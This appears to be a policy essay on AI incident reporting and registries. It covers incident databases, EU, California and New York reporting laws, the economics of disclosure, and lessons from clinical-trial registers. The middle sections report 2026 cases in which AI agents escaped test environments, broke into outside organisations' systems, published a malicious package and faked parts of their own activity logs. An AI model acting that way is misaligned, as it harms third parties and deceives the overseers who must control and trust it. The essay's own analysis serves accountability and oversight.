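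Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions these collections use.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | Public submissions, mostly of news stories | Reputable news media | Public submissions and published accounts |
| Sorting | Human editors | Software | Human editors |
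| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | An event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm |
| Near misses | Included | Labelled "hazards" | Included |

Small differences in how an incident is defined affect which cases count. The AI Incident Database requires only an alleged harm, so its editors can list a case before anybody has proved what happened. AIAAIC's definition requires that an event become public, so an accident that a company keeps secret doesn't count as an incident until somebody reveals it.

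*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents on 13 October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports, or between four and five per incident. Its incident numbers have since reached at least 1697. Totals from the three collections aren't comparable, because a collection that includes near misses will be larger than one that leaves them out, even if both use the same news sources.

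All three depend heavily on the press. Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, Sean McGregor, examined how well this works for self-driving cars. The database had 75 such incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 reports in total. It had no incidents in 57% of those months, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report its collisions, so the researchers could compare the news-based record with a compulsory one. They tried to correct the news-based counts for delays, media attention and miles driven, but concluded that the statistics were still inadequate for judging risk without a panel of experts to interpret them.

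An incident count can rise for several reasons. If twice as many people use a product and journalists become 50% more likely to report each failure, the number of recorded incidents triples (2 × 1.5), even though the product is as safe as before.

The press also relies on the databases. The AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian ran a headline that attributed a similar finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues give this as a self-critical example of how much weight readers give to a database's informal statements.

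News stories seldom explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that reporting to public databases is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or followed malicious ones found on a web page.

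### What near misses add

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose 100 times in a year, and pharmacists catch 99 of the mistakes. A register that includes only harms would have one entry, which would look like a freak accident. If it also included near misses, it would have 100 entries, which would show both a pattern of errors and that the pharmacists' check usually works.

An Anthropic model filed visa applications by mistake, but they were not processed. This fits the AI Incident Database's definition of a "near harm", but under the OECD's definitions it would be at most a hazard. Like the OECD, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, defines an incident by its harmful consequences. In it, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents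 and sharing near misses.

The main argument against including near misses is volume. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If a registry received 20,000 reports a year and spent 15 minutes on each, it would need 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time staff. If it spent 20 hours on each, it would need more than 200. A registry could therefore read a short form for every near miss but investigate only a few.

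The registry should also label near misses separately, as the OECD does. Otherwise a developer that looks hard for its own near misses will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

### Where the law requires a report

Four legal duties matter most for frontier models. The EU's AI Act contains two, one for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and one for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The other two are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

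| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority | The Act does not require publication of the report |
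| EU, models with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Act does not require publication of the report |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a law enforcement or public safety agency for the 24-hour notice | An annual summary without names, from 2027 |
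| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual report |

The start dates differ too. California's duty has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. The EU's duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, in many cases until as late as December 2027.

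New York's law originally covered incidents on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. On 27 March 2026, before the law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that closely follows California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. New York's reporting deadline is still much shorter than California's, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that developers must report an incident even if they have only a "reasonable belief" that it happened. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also uses California's definition.

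That definition covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
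- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and has to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the provision on deception can apply before anybody is hurt. The others leave surprising gaps. For example, if a chatbot gave one user fatal medical advice, the death would be a critical safety incident only if it involved a loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights.

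California receives the reports confidentially through its Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that early choices, including how incident information is sorted, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

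### The test-environment disclosures of 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left the environments meant to contain them during cybersecurity tests and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had an open connection because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran tests for it.

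The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI saw agents using Internet access that they weren't supposed to have |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public that an AI agent had broken into its systems |
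| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to connect its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and told the public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its own test records and found three break-ins, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations, one of which it had trouble reaching |
| 30 July | Anthropic told the public |
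| 26 August | OpenAI published a full technical report |

The legal deadlines would have depended on what counted as the event. If it was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI recognised as its own agents' work on 20 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and a 15-day one on 4 August. If it was the agents' escape onto the Internet, which a team noticed in late May, the 15 days would have ended in mid-June, about a month before the break-in. This is the clearest case so far for reporting near misses, although nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the break-in. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents were doing, even though some of their colleagues had seen part of it.

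OpenAI notified the European authorities, but a Californian official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the state's law had not required a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The emergency services office later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. New York's reporting duty had not yet begun.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already tested the event against California's definition in July. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the provision on deception could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though it was unclear from the public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The deception also had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and this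 condition was arguably met because the test was designed to measure hacking ability. The hardest condition to establish was a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Some of the missing evidence came out in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after an investigation with Redwood Research that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes deception much easier to argue, although the question of catastrophic risk remains open. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that a developer has to report only if the facts already show deception and increased risk, even though reports are meant to help people discover such facts.

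They suggest that developers report unexpected events that show dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody has been harmed. To limit the extra work, developers would send a brief notice at first and a full account once they have dealt with the emergency, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. This seems right for a registry too, because a short first form makes it practical to require reports of many kinds of event.

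The politics have moved in the same direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans.

The decision was much easier for the people running the public databases. Agents had entered real organisations' systems and the press had covered the story widely, so the events fit all three definitions fairly well. But before the companies disclosed the events, they could have listed very little. Anthropic's earliest case had gone unrecorded since April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

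### How one event becomes several entries, or none

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face published its account without knowing whose model was responsible. An editor opening an entry on 16 July would have had to list the developer as "unknown". Five days later OpenAI identified the models as its own, and a second editor, or a program that matched reports by model name, could easily have opened another entry for the same incident.

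Dates would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI's August timeline starts on 12 May, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to examine only 26 June to 13 July. The European Commission's draft reporting form for high-risk systems has fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, does not define "end date". One company might enter the day it fixed the system, and another the day the harm stopped.

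The list of victims also grew when OpenAI (2026) said in a July update that agents in the Hugging Face case had used four accounts on four other services. If Hugging Face, OpenAI and each of those services had filed a report, one event would have produced at least six reports.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents, but other totals are just as accurate, depending on the unit counted.

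| What is counted | Total in Anthropic's July account |
|---|---|
| Test runs that led to a break-in | 6 |
| Organisations broken into | 3 |
| Models involved | 3 |
| Misunderstandings about Internet access | 1 |

Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted them as one incident. In another case, an agent published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic counted this as one incident too, involving the one organisation whose systems the agent then entered. SecurityWeek reports that a wider search later found a fourth incident, in an environment that the same partner had built. This raised Anthropic's total from three to four, though someone counting causes could reasonably have kept the total at one.

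None of these methods is dishonest, but a developer that chooses its own method will be tempted to pick the one that gives the smallest number. If one developer reports three incidents and another reports six, the difference may come only from how they count.

Events can also go unrecorded. Mission Local lists several that California's law did not cover, including unauthorised access by Meta's agents and a case in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The public learned of the German case from Reuters, and without that reporting it might not have been recorded anywhere.

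### A shared identifier and a rule for repeated failures

Software security has partly solved this problem. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system has assigned identifying numbers to publicly known software flaws. Companies, governments and news sites use the same numbers, so a reader can collect what has been written about a flaw without guessing whether two descriptions refer to the same one. A flaw has one number no matter how many attackers exploit it.

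An incident registry could do something similar, but it needs to assign numbers to both events and their causes. Whoever received the first report of an event would get an event number from the registry and pass it on to everyone involved. Hugging Face would have received the number by 16 July, and OpenAI could have put it on its own report five days later. A regulator could attach the same number to a confidential filing without revealing its contents.

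For repeated failures, the registry could use three rules:

1. Each organisation that an incident affects gets its own event number, however many attempts it took to cause the harm. Anthropic's four runs against the same organisation are one event.
2. Events with the same underlying cause also share a cause number. Anthropic's July incidents would be three events with one cause, and the later discovery would add an event but probably not a cause.
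3. When one fault harms many individuals in the same way, the registry opens a single event and records an estimate of how many people it affected. A chatbot that gave the same bad advice to 10,000 users would not fill the index with 10,000 entries.

The registry would publish totals for both events and causes. A developer with 50 events from one cause has a different problem from one with 50 events from 50 causes, and readers need both totals to see which problem a developer has.

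The rules will not settle every case. The four accounts on other services would probably be separate events under the first rule, but an editor might think account holders who lost nothing should not count as affected organisations. Causes are harder to settle, because investigators often don't know them for weeks and two failures that look alike may turn out to be unrelated. Early cause numbers would therefore have to be provisional, and an editor who merged two entries should keep both old numbers working so that earlier citations still lead to the merged entry. The registry's editors should make the final decision, since a developer may prefer to have many failures filed under one number.

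Editors can disagree about classification as well as matching. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. This is tolerable for categories, because a reader can use more than one scheme, but it wouldn't work for identifiers, which are useful only if everybody uses the same one for the same incident.

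### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in 2024 for a hybrid reporting system. Developers and other responsible organisations would have to report certain incidents. They and others could report more voluntarily, and the public would have its own channel. In 2025 Dixon and Frase set out what a compulsory report should contain, including the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people or organisations affected, and the context. They count near misses as incidents.

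The argument for combining channels is that each group sees different things. The events of 2026 support this. Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI had made the connection, so a system that took reports only from developers would have received the news later. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the organisations it reached had noticed nothing and so had nothing to report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that some harms, especially those spread thinly over many people, may come to light only if the people affected report them.

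Voluntary reports alone would leave much to the developer's discretion. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Helen Toner, who heads CSET, said that the company "should share far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Relying only on compulsory reports would require lawmakers to choose the right trigger, and California's did not cover this event. California's law also lets the public report critical safety incidents, but the same narrow definition applies to those reports.

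More channels will also bring more duplicates. Suppose developers report 50% of incidents because they have to, other organisations voluntarily report 30%, and citizens report 20%. If these reports are independent, the chance that nobody reports an incident is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28%.

| | Compulsory channel only | All three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 50 | 100 |
| Incidents covered | 50 | 72 |
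| Duplicate reports | 0 | 28 |

The extra channels add 22 incidents, but also 28 duplicates. The percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold widely. Real duplicates would probably cluster around famous cases, which many people report, while obscure ones would still get one report or none.

This objection is a good reason to build the matching system before opening the channels, but a weak reason to keep them closed, because a second report often adds information. For example, Hugging Face knew what had happened on its own servers, and OpenAI knew which models had done it.

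Duplicates can help estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. In the example, developers report 50 incidents and citizens report 20, with an average of 10 appearing in both sets. Citizens thus report a fifth of the developers' incidents (10 out of 50). If they also report a fifth of all incidents, their 20 reports imply a total of about 100.

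The method works only if the two groups report independently, and often they won't. Publicity prompts both to report the same cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If developers conceal the incidents that citizens notice, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The estimate also depends on editors correctly matching reports of the same incident. If they recognised only five of the ten shared incidents, the estimated total would double to 200.

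## Why competing developers report or withhold

Good rules for storing and counting records achieve little if the organisations that hold the records don't submit them. CoRR had trouble attracting papers at first, even though its contributors wanted as many readers as possible.

### CoRR's slow start

After the initial burst, authors sent CoRR about one paper a day. Halpern had put its total at about 1,800, but later accepted critics' lower figure of roughly 1,600 for December 1999 and attributed the difference to an addition error. The critics compared this with the more than 27,000 papers in NCSTRL. Halpern called the comparison a bit unfair, since NCSTRL's papers went back to 1958, but thought it gave an idea of how many papers CoRR could attract.

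The critics wanted more promotion, stronger support from CoRR's sponsors and closer ties with journals. Halpern agreed about promotion but thought the real problems were "lack of awareness, author inertia, and user interface". Even Halpern sent the article about CoRR to an ACM journal, partly because he doubted that the right readers would see it on CoRR.

Halpern planned to improve the interface and bring in whole collections, such as conference proceedings, hoping that other authors would follow once enough people were posting. Early signs suggested this might work. In the first 15 days of March 2000, when one workshop was putting its proceedings on CoRR, the archive received 66 papers, 50% more than in any full month since its first.

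By September 2026, arXiv as a whole was receiving papers at about 19 times its rate in the late 1990s. Part of this growth was probably momentum, since each new paper gives readers more reason to look at arXiv and authors more reason to post there.

Publicity and better software could overcome Halpern's three obstacles because none of them was a wish to keep a paper from its readers. A developer may also find a registry's forms tedious, but its willingness to report depends on what the report contains. It would gladly fill in a long form to report that its model gives harmful answers only 0.1% of the time, but might withhold a figure of 12% even if the form were short.

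Competing developers also have a reason to avoid reporting first, because the first to list its incidents may look like the only one that has had any. Authors who joined CoRR, by contrast, gained from the presence of those already there.

### The argument that silence doesn't pay

Some economists have argued that sellers will reveal even bad news when no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be vague, for instance by promising "at least six". A buyer should take this to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the exact number.

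*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result, in which buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose that every developer has tested its model, that the results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that customers value a model at its expected quality. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model is average, at 0.5, so every developer with a better result will publish it. The silent developers now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. The average falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a law requiring disclosure would add little to a law against lying.

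The argument that competing developers will disclose results voluntarily depends on demanding assumptions, including that buyers can easily check a claim, as they can by counting apples. But a model can have two valid scores on the same benchmark, as GPT-6.2 Astra does, so even a true score can mislead a buyer who doesn't know how the tester got it.

Buyers also have to notice what is missing and assume the worst. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) questions whether the market for AI works this way. It argues that when many similar products compete, designers can attract more users with flattery and other cues that make a system seem trustworthy than with information users could verify.

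### When silence is ambiguous

Another assumption is that everybody knows the seller has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the resulting model, a manager may have no news and can't prove having none, so investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager has bad news or no news.

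Smith sets out the general version in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. To apply it to AI developers, suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that each developer has a test result only with probability q. Developers with a result publish it if it is at least some cutoff, t.

There are then two kinds of silent developer. A share 1 − q of all developers have no result, and their average quality is 1/2. A share qt have a result below the cutoff, and their average quality is t/2. Customers can't tell them apart, so they value every silent developer at the average for the whole group:

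[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives:

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is t = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)). If 80% of developers have a result, q is 0.8 and the cutoff t is √0.2 ÷ (1 + √0.2), or about 0.31. Developers with results below 0.31 withhold them.

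| Developers with a result | Cutoff | Developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When 80% of developers have a test result, a fifth have nothing to publish, and about another quarter of all developers withhold their results. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so developers that haven't run the test lose out. Customers value them at 0.31, although their models are average. Even when 99% have a result, a tenth of all developers publish nothing.

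### Registering a test before running it

A registry could remove this ambiguity by having developers enter each test before they run it and give a due date for the result. Once that date passes, everybody knows that the developer either has a result or did not finish on time. If it did finish, q is 1 for that test, the cutoff falls to zero, and Grossman's argument applies again. Dye similarly shows in a later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, that the cutoff falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information.

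Developers can also register in advance how they will interpret a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks a developer to state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Without advance registration, a developer whose model scored 40% on a test of dangerous knowledge could decide afterwards that the danger begins at 50%.

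Advance registration still fails if a developer first runs the test privately. It also doesn't prevent publication from harming the developer, since a poor result can help a plaintiff and a detailed one can help a competitor. Suppose everybody knows that a developer has a result, but publishing it harms the developer by an amount c, on the same 0 to 1 scale as the result. Smith's condition for the cutoff t is then t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, developers with results below 0.2 stay silent, even though everybody knows they ran the test.

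Disclosure costs can also make silence ambiguous again. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines Dye's model with the cost models by assuming that each firm's cost varies and that only the firm knows it. A developer might withhold a biological test because the details would help someone make a weapon, or because the model did alarmingly well, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

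The template from Reuel and colleagues helps a little because it includes questions about which legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication and which audiences received the results at each stage. A registry could go further and have an independent expert confirm that a claim of danger is genuine.

These models are too pessimistic about whether companies will disclose bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial amount of it when they fitted their own model to companies' earnings forecasts, though the simpler models rule it out. Smith suggests that managers may volunteer bad news to build a reputation for being forthcoming, or because they fear a lawsuit if they don't. The threat of lawsuits can therefore encourage disclosure as well as discourage it.

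### Clinical trial registers

Medicine has had public registers with competing contributors for over twenty years. A drug company has a reason to hide a failed trial if publishing it may lower the share price, but doctors may then go on prescribing a drug that doesn't work.

The largest American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and began accepting results in 2008. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that a 2007 law and later rules require the people responsible for certain trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date. The register listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law doesn't cover most of them.

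The World Health Organization (WHO) links national registers in a way that resembles NCSTRL after it switched to harvesting. According to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, WHO's portal collects a standard set of data from registers that WHO has accredited. The portal doesn't register trials itself. WHO's rule is stricter than the American one because researchers must register a trial before they enrol anybody. BioMed Central's *The WHO International Clinical Trials Registry Platform* (2020) reports that the network grew from three registers in 2006 to 18 by 2020, and that they follow published standards the network agreed on. An AI registry could copy this arrangement if governments insist on keeping their own registers.

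Medical journals gave researchers a strong reason to take part in 2005, when their editors made registration a condition of publication.

### How many results are still missing

Counting the trials missing from a register requires another list of the trials that took place. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) used the files of ethics committees, which have to approve a trial before it starts. The study followed 347 trials that committees in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved in 2016, and searched for results about eight and a half years later.

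| | Industry sponsor | Other sponsor | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never registered | 2.8% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Registered after enrolling the first patient | 5.0% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Results posted in a register | 84.5% | 10.2% | 49.0% |
| No results anywhere | 8.3% | 33.7% | 20.5% |

Companies did much better at reporting than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, although they had more money at stake. Neglect probably explains most of the gap. A large company has staff whose job is to file reports, and it will need the regulator's approval again, while a university researcher may have moved on to the next grant.

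Reporting rates for trials that stopped early also suggest neglect. All 12 trials that ended because the treatment seemed unlikely to work released their results, as did five of the six that ended because of harm. Only 30 of the 49 that stopped because they couldn't recruit enough patients did so. The numbers are small, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if sponsors mainly hid bad news.

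Speich and colleagues also found that results were available for 59.3% of the trials approved in the early 2000s, 81.9% of those approved in 2012 and 79.5% of those approved in 2016. Registration and the rules around it probably contributed to the early rise, but progress then stalled.

Before the 2007 law, companies often hid unfavourable trial results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials supporting psychiatric and neurological drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2005 and 2014. Among trials that predated the law's requirements, all 72 with positive results appeared in journals. Of the 29 without positive results, ten never appeared and seven appeared with a misleading interpretation.

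The share of trials on the register rose from 64% before the law to 100% after it, and the share with results there rose from 10% to 100%. All six later trials without positive results appeared in journals, one with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few to show much about publication, because even if a third of such trials still went unpublished, all six would be published about 9% of the time by chance. The change in registration is far too large to be chance. But these companies were seeking FDA approval to sell a drug, so they had an unusually good reason to follow the agency's rules.

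Compliance is much worse across all the trials the law covers. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) called it poor and not improving in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, and thought weak enforcement was the likely cause. Health Exec's *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results* gives their figures. Of 4,209 trials with results due, 1,722 (41%) reported within the year allowed, and 1,523 (36%) had reported nothing by September 2019.

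FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be required to report results had none on the register. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026), but the reminders were not a formal enforcement action. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

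Purely voluntary standards did even worse. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that about 90% of the universities' due trials had no results on the American register. The legal duty covered only four of these trials. Some of the others may have had results in journals, which the study did not count.

A filed result may still be wrong. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the register with papers on late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work in which some researchers avoided the deadline for disclosing results by leaving finished trials marked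 "ongoing" indefinitely.

An AI registry should therefore set the due date for results when a developer registers a test, and show the test as overdue after that date whatever status the developer gives it. It could publish a ranking of developers by overdue results. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science ranks trial sponsors this way in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* because the FDA doesn't track compliance publicly.

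An equivalent of the ethics committees is harder to find. A developer needs nobody's approval to test its own model, so no outsider has a list of the tests to compare with the registry. An auditor with access to the developer's computing records could reconstruct part of such a list.

### What AI developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025) found that companies tended to report evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but gave much less information about their methods and were weak on outside involvement and whether anyone could repeat the tests. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and Klyman suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

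If that is right, a public ranking can end the worst secrecy but won't produce full disclosure. This also differs from Grossman's argument, which predicts that a developer with good methods will want to show them.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many other details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. The developers did especially poorly at giving example questions and describing how they had tried to bring out a model's full ability, and without that description readers can't judge a reassuring result.

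Promises about disclosure vary even more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 12 developers scores from 0% to 77% for their commitments to share evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest because it promised summaries to the public, government and its own staff. Google DeepMind got 43% because it aimed to inform authorities about some serious risks but did not commit to publishing results. All 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

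These scores measure written promises, and developers have since gone further in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. However, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

There is less evidence about incidents, because researchers can't count those that developers don't disclose. The disclosures of July 2026 fit Dye's model fairly well. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, when people already knew that some developer had something to report. OpenAI's announcement gave outsiders a reason to ask whether other developers' agents had escaped too, which made silence riskier. Anthropic disclosed its own three break-ins nine days later. It may also have wanted a reputation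 for openness, or thought that the victims should know.

### What would make developers report

A legal duty to report is the most direct remedy for withholding, and the record of clinical trials suggests that it would help. But someone has to enforce it. A company that expects only a reminder may reasonably delay an embarrassing report. Even the maximum American penalty for reporting a trial a year late is $3.65 million, which is small compared with the revenue from a successful drug or a frontier model. A duty also applies only to incidents that meet its legal definition, and California's definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

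Enforcement should be easier for AI in one way. The FDA oversees thousands of sponsors, many of them small, while a regulator of frontier models would have only a handful of rich companies to watch.

Protection from liability lowers the cost of publishing. In the cost model, the cutoff is twice the cost, so lowering the cost from 0.1 to 0.05 would reduce the share of developers that stay silent from 20% to 10%. A law could stop plaintiffs from using an incident report as evidence while leaving them free to sue over the incident and prove the facts in other ways. Full immunity would go too far, because it would let a developer escape responsibility for serious harm by being the first to report it and would remove the fear of lawsuits that sometimes leads firms to disclose.

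*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protection for employees who report wrongdoing and safe harbours for third-party evaluators, which are legal assurances that they won't face legal action for good-faith testing.

Customers could make reporting a condition of purchase. A hospital group or government department might refuse to buy a model unless the developer had registered its safety tests in advance and had no overdue results. This would reward honest developers without a new law, much as the journals' rule did for trials. Wan and Klyman found that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored above average for transparency. This may be because business customers ask more questions, but other differences between the companies could also explain it.

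A buyer's condition that developers report has to apply before the sale. The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will do further studies later. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS) describes research in which companies completed such studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned. But *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many required studies are behind schedule or overdue. Both can be true, because a company whose product is already on the market can finish the studies without hurrying. Buyers of AI models would also need to act together, because one hospital is a small customer and a developer could sell to others instead.

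Third-party reports help because a developer can't deny that someone else's test took place. But outsiders often depend on developers for access, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that more detailed reports could make developers less willing to take part voluntarily. It recommends giving developers narrow rights to remove sensitive material, while evaluators keep editorial control and explain whether the cuts affect their conclusions. The evaluator could also register the assessment when it begins, so that readers could see a report was missing if the developer later blocked publication.

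### The risk of discouraging developers from looking

Penalties may make developers search less for problems. Suppose customers value an untested model at the average, 0.5. If the developer must publish whatever it finds, the model's expected value after a test is still 0.5, so the developer gains nothing by testing. With a fine of 0.2 for any result below 0.25, testing loses the developer 0.05 on average (a 0.25 chance of losing 0.2). A developer that could hide a bad result would have more reason to test.

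This calculation leaves out an important reason for testing, which is to fix faults before they hurt anybody. But the objection still has some force, especially for rare failures that could go unnoticed for years. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by searching its own test records. If each reported break-in had brought an automatic fine, Anthropic would have saved money by not searching.

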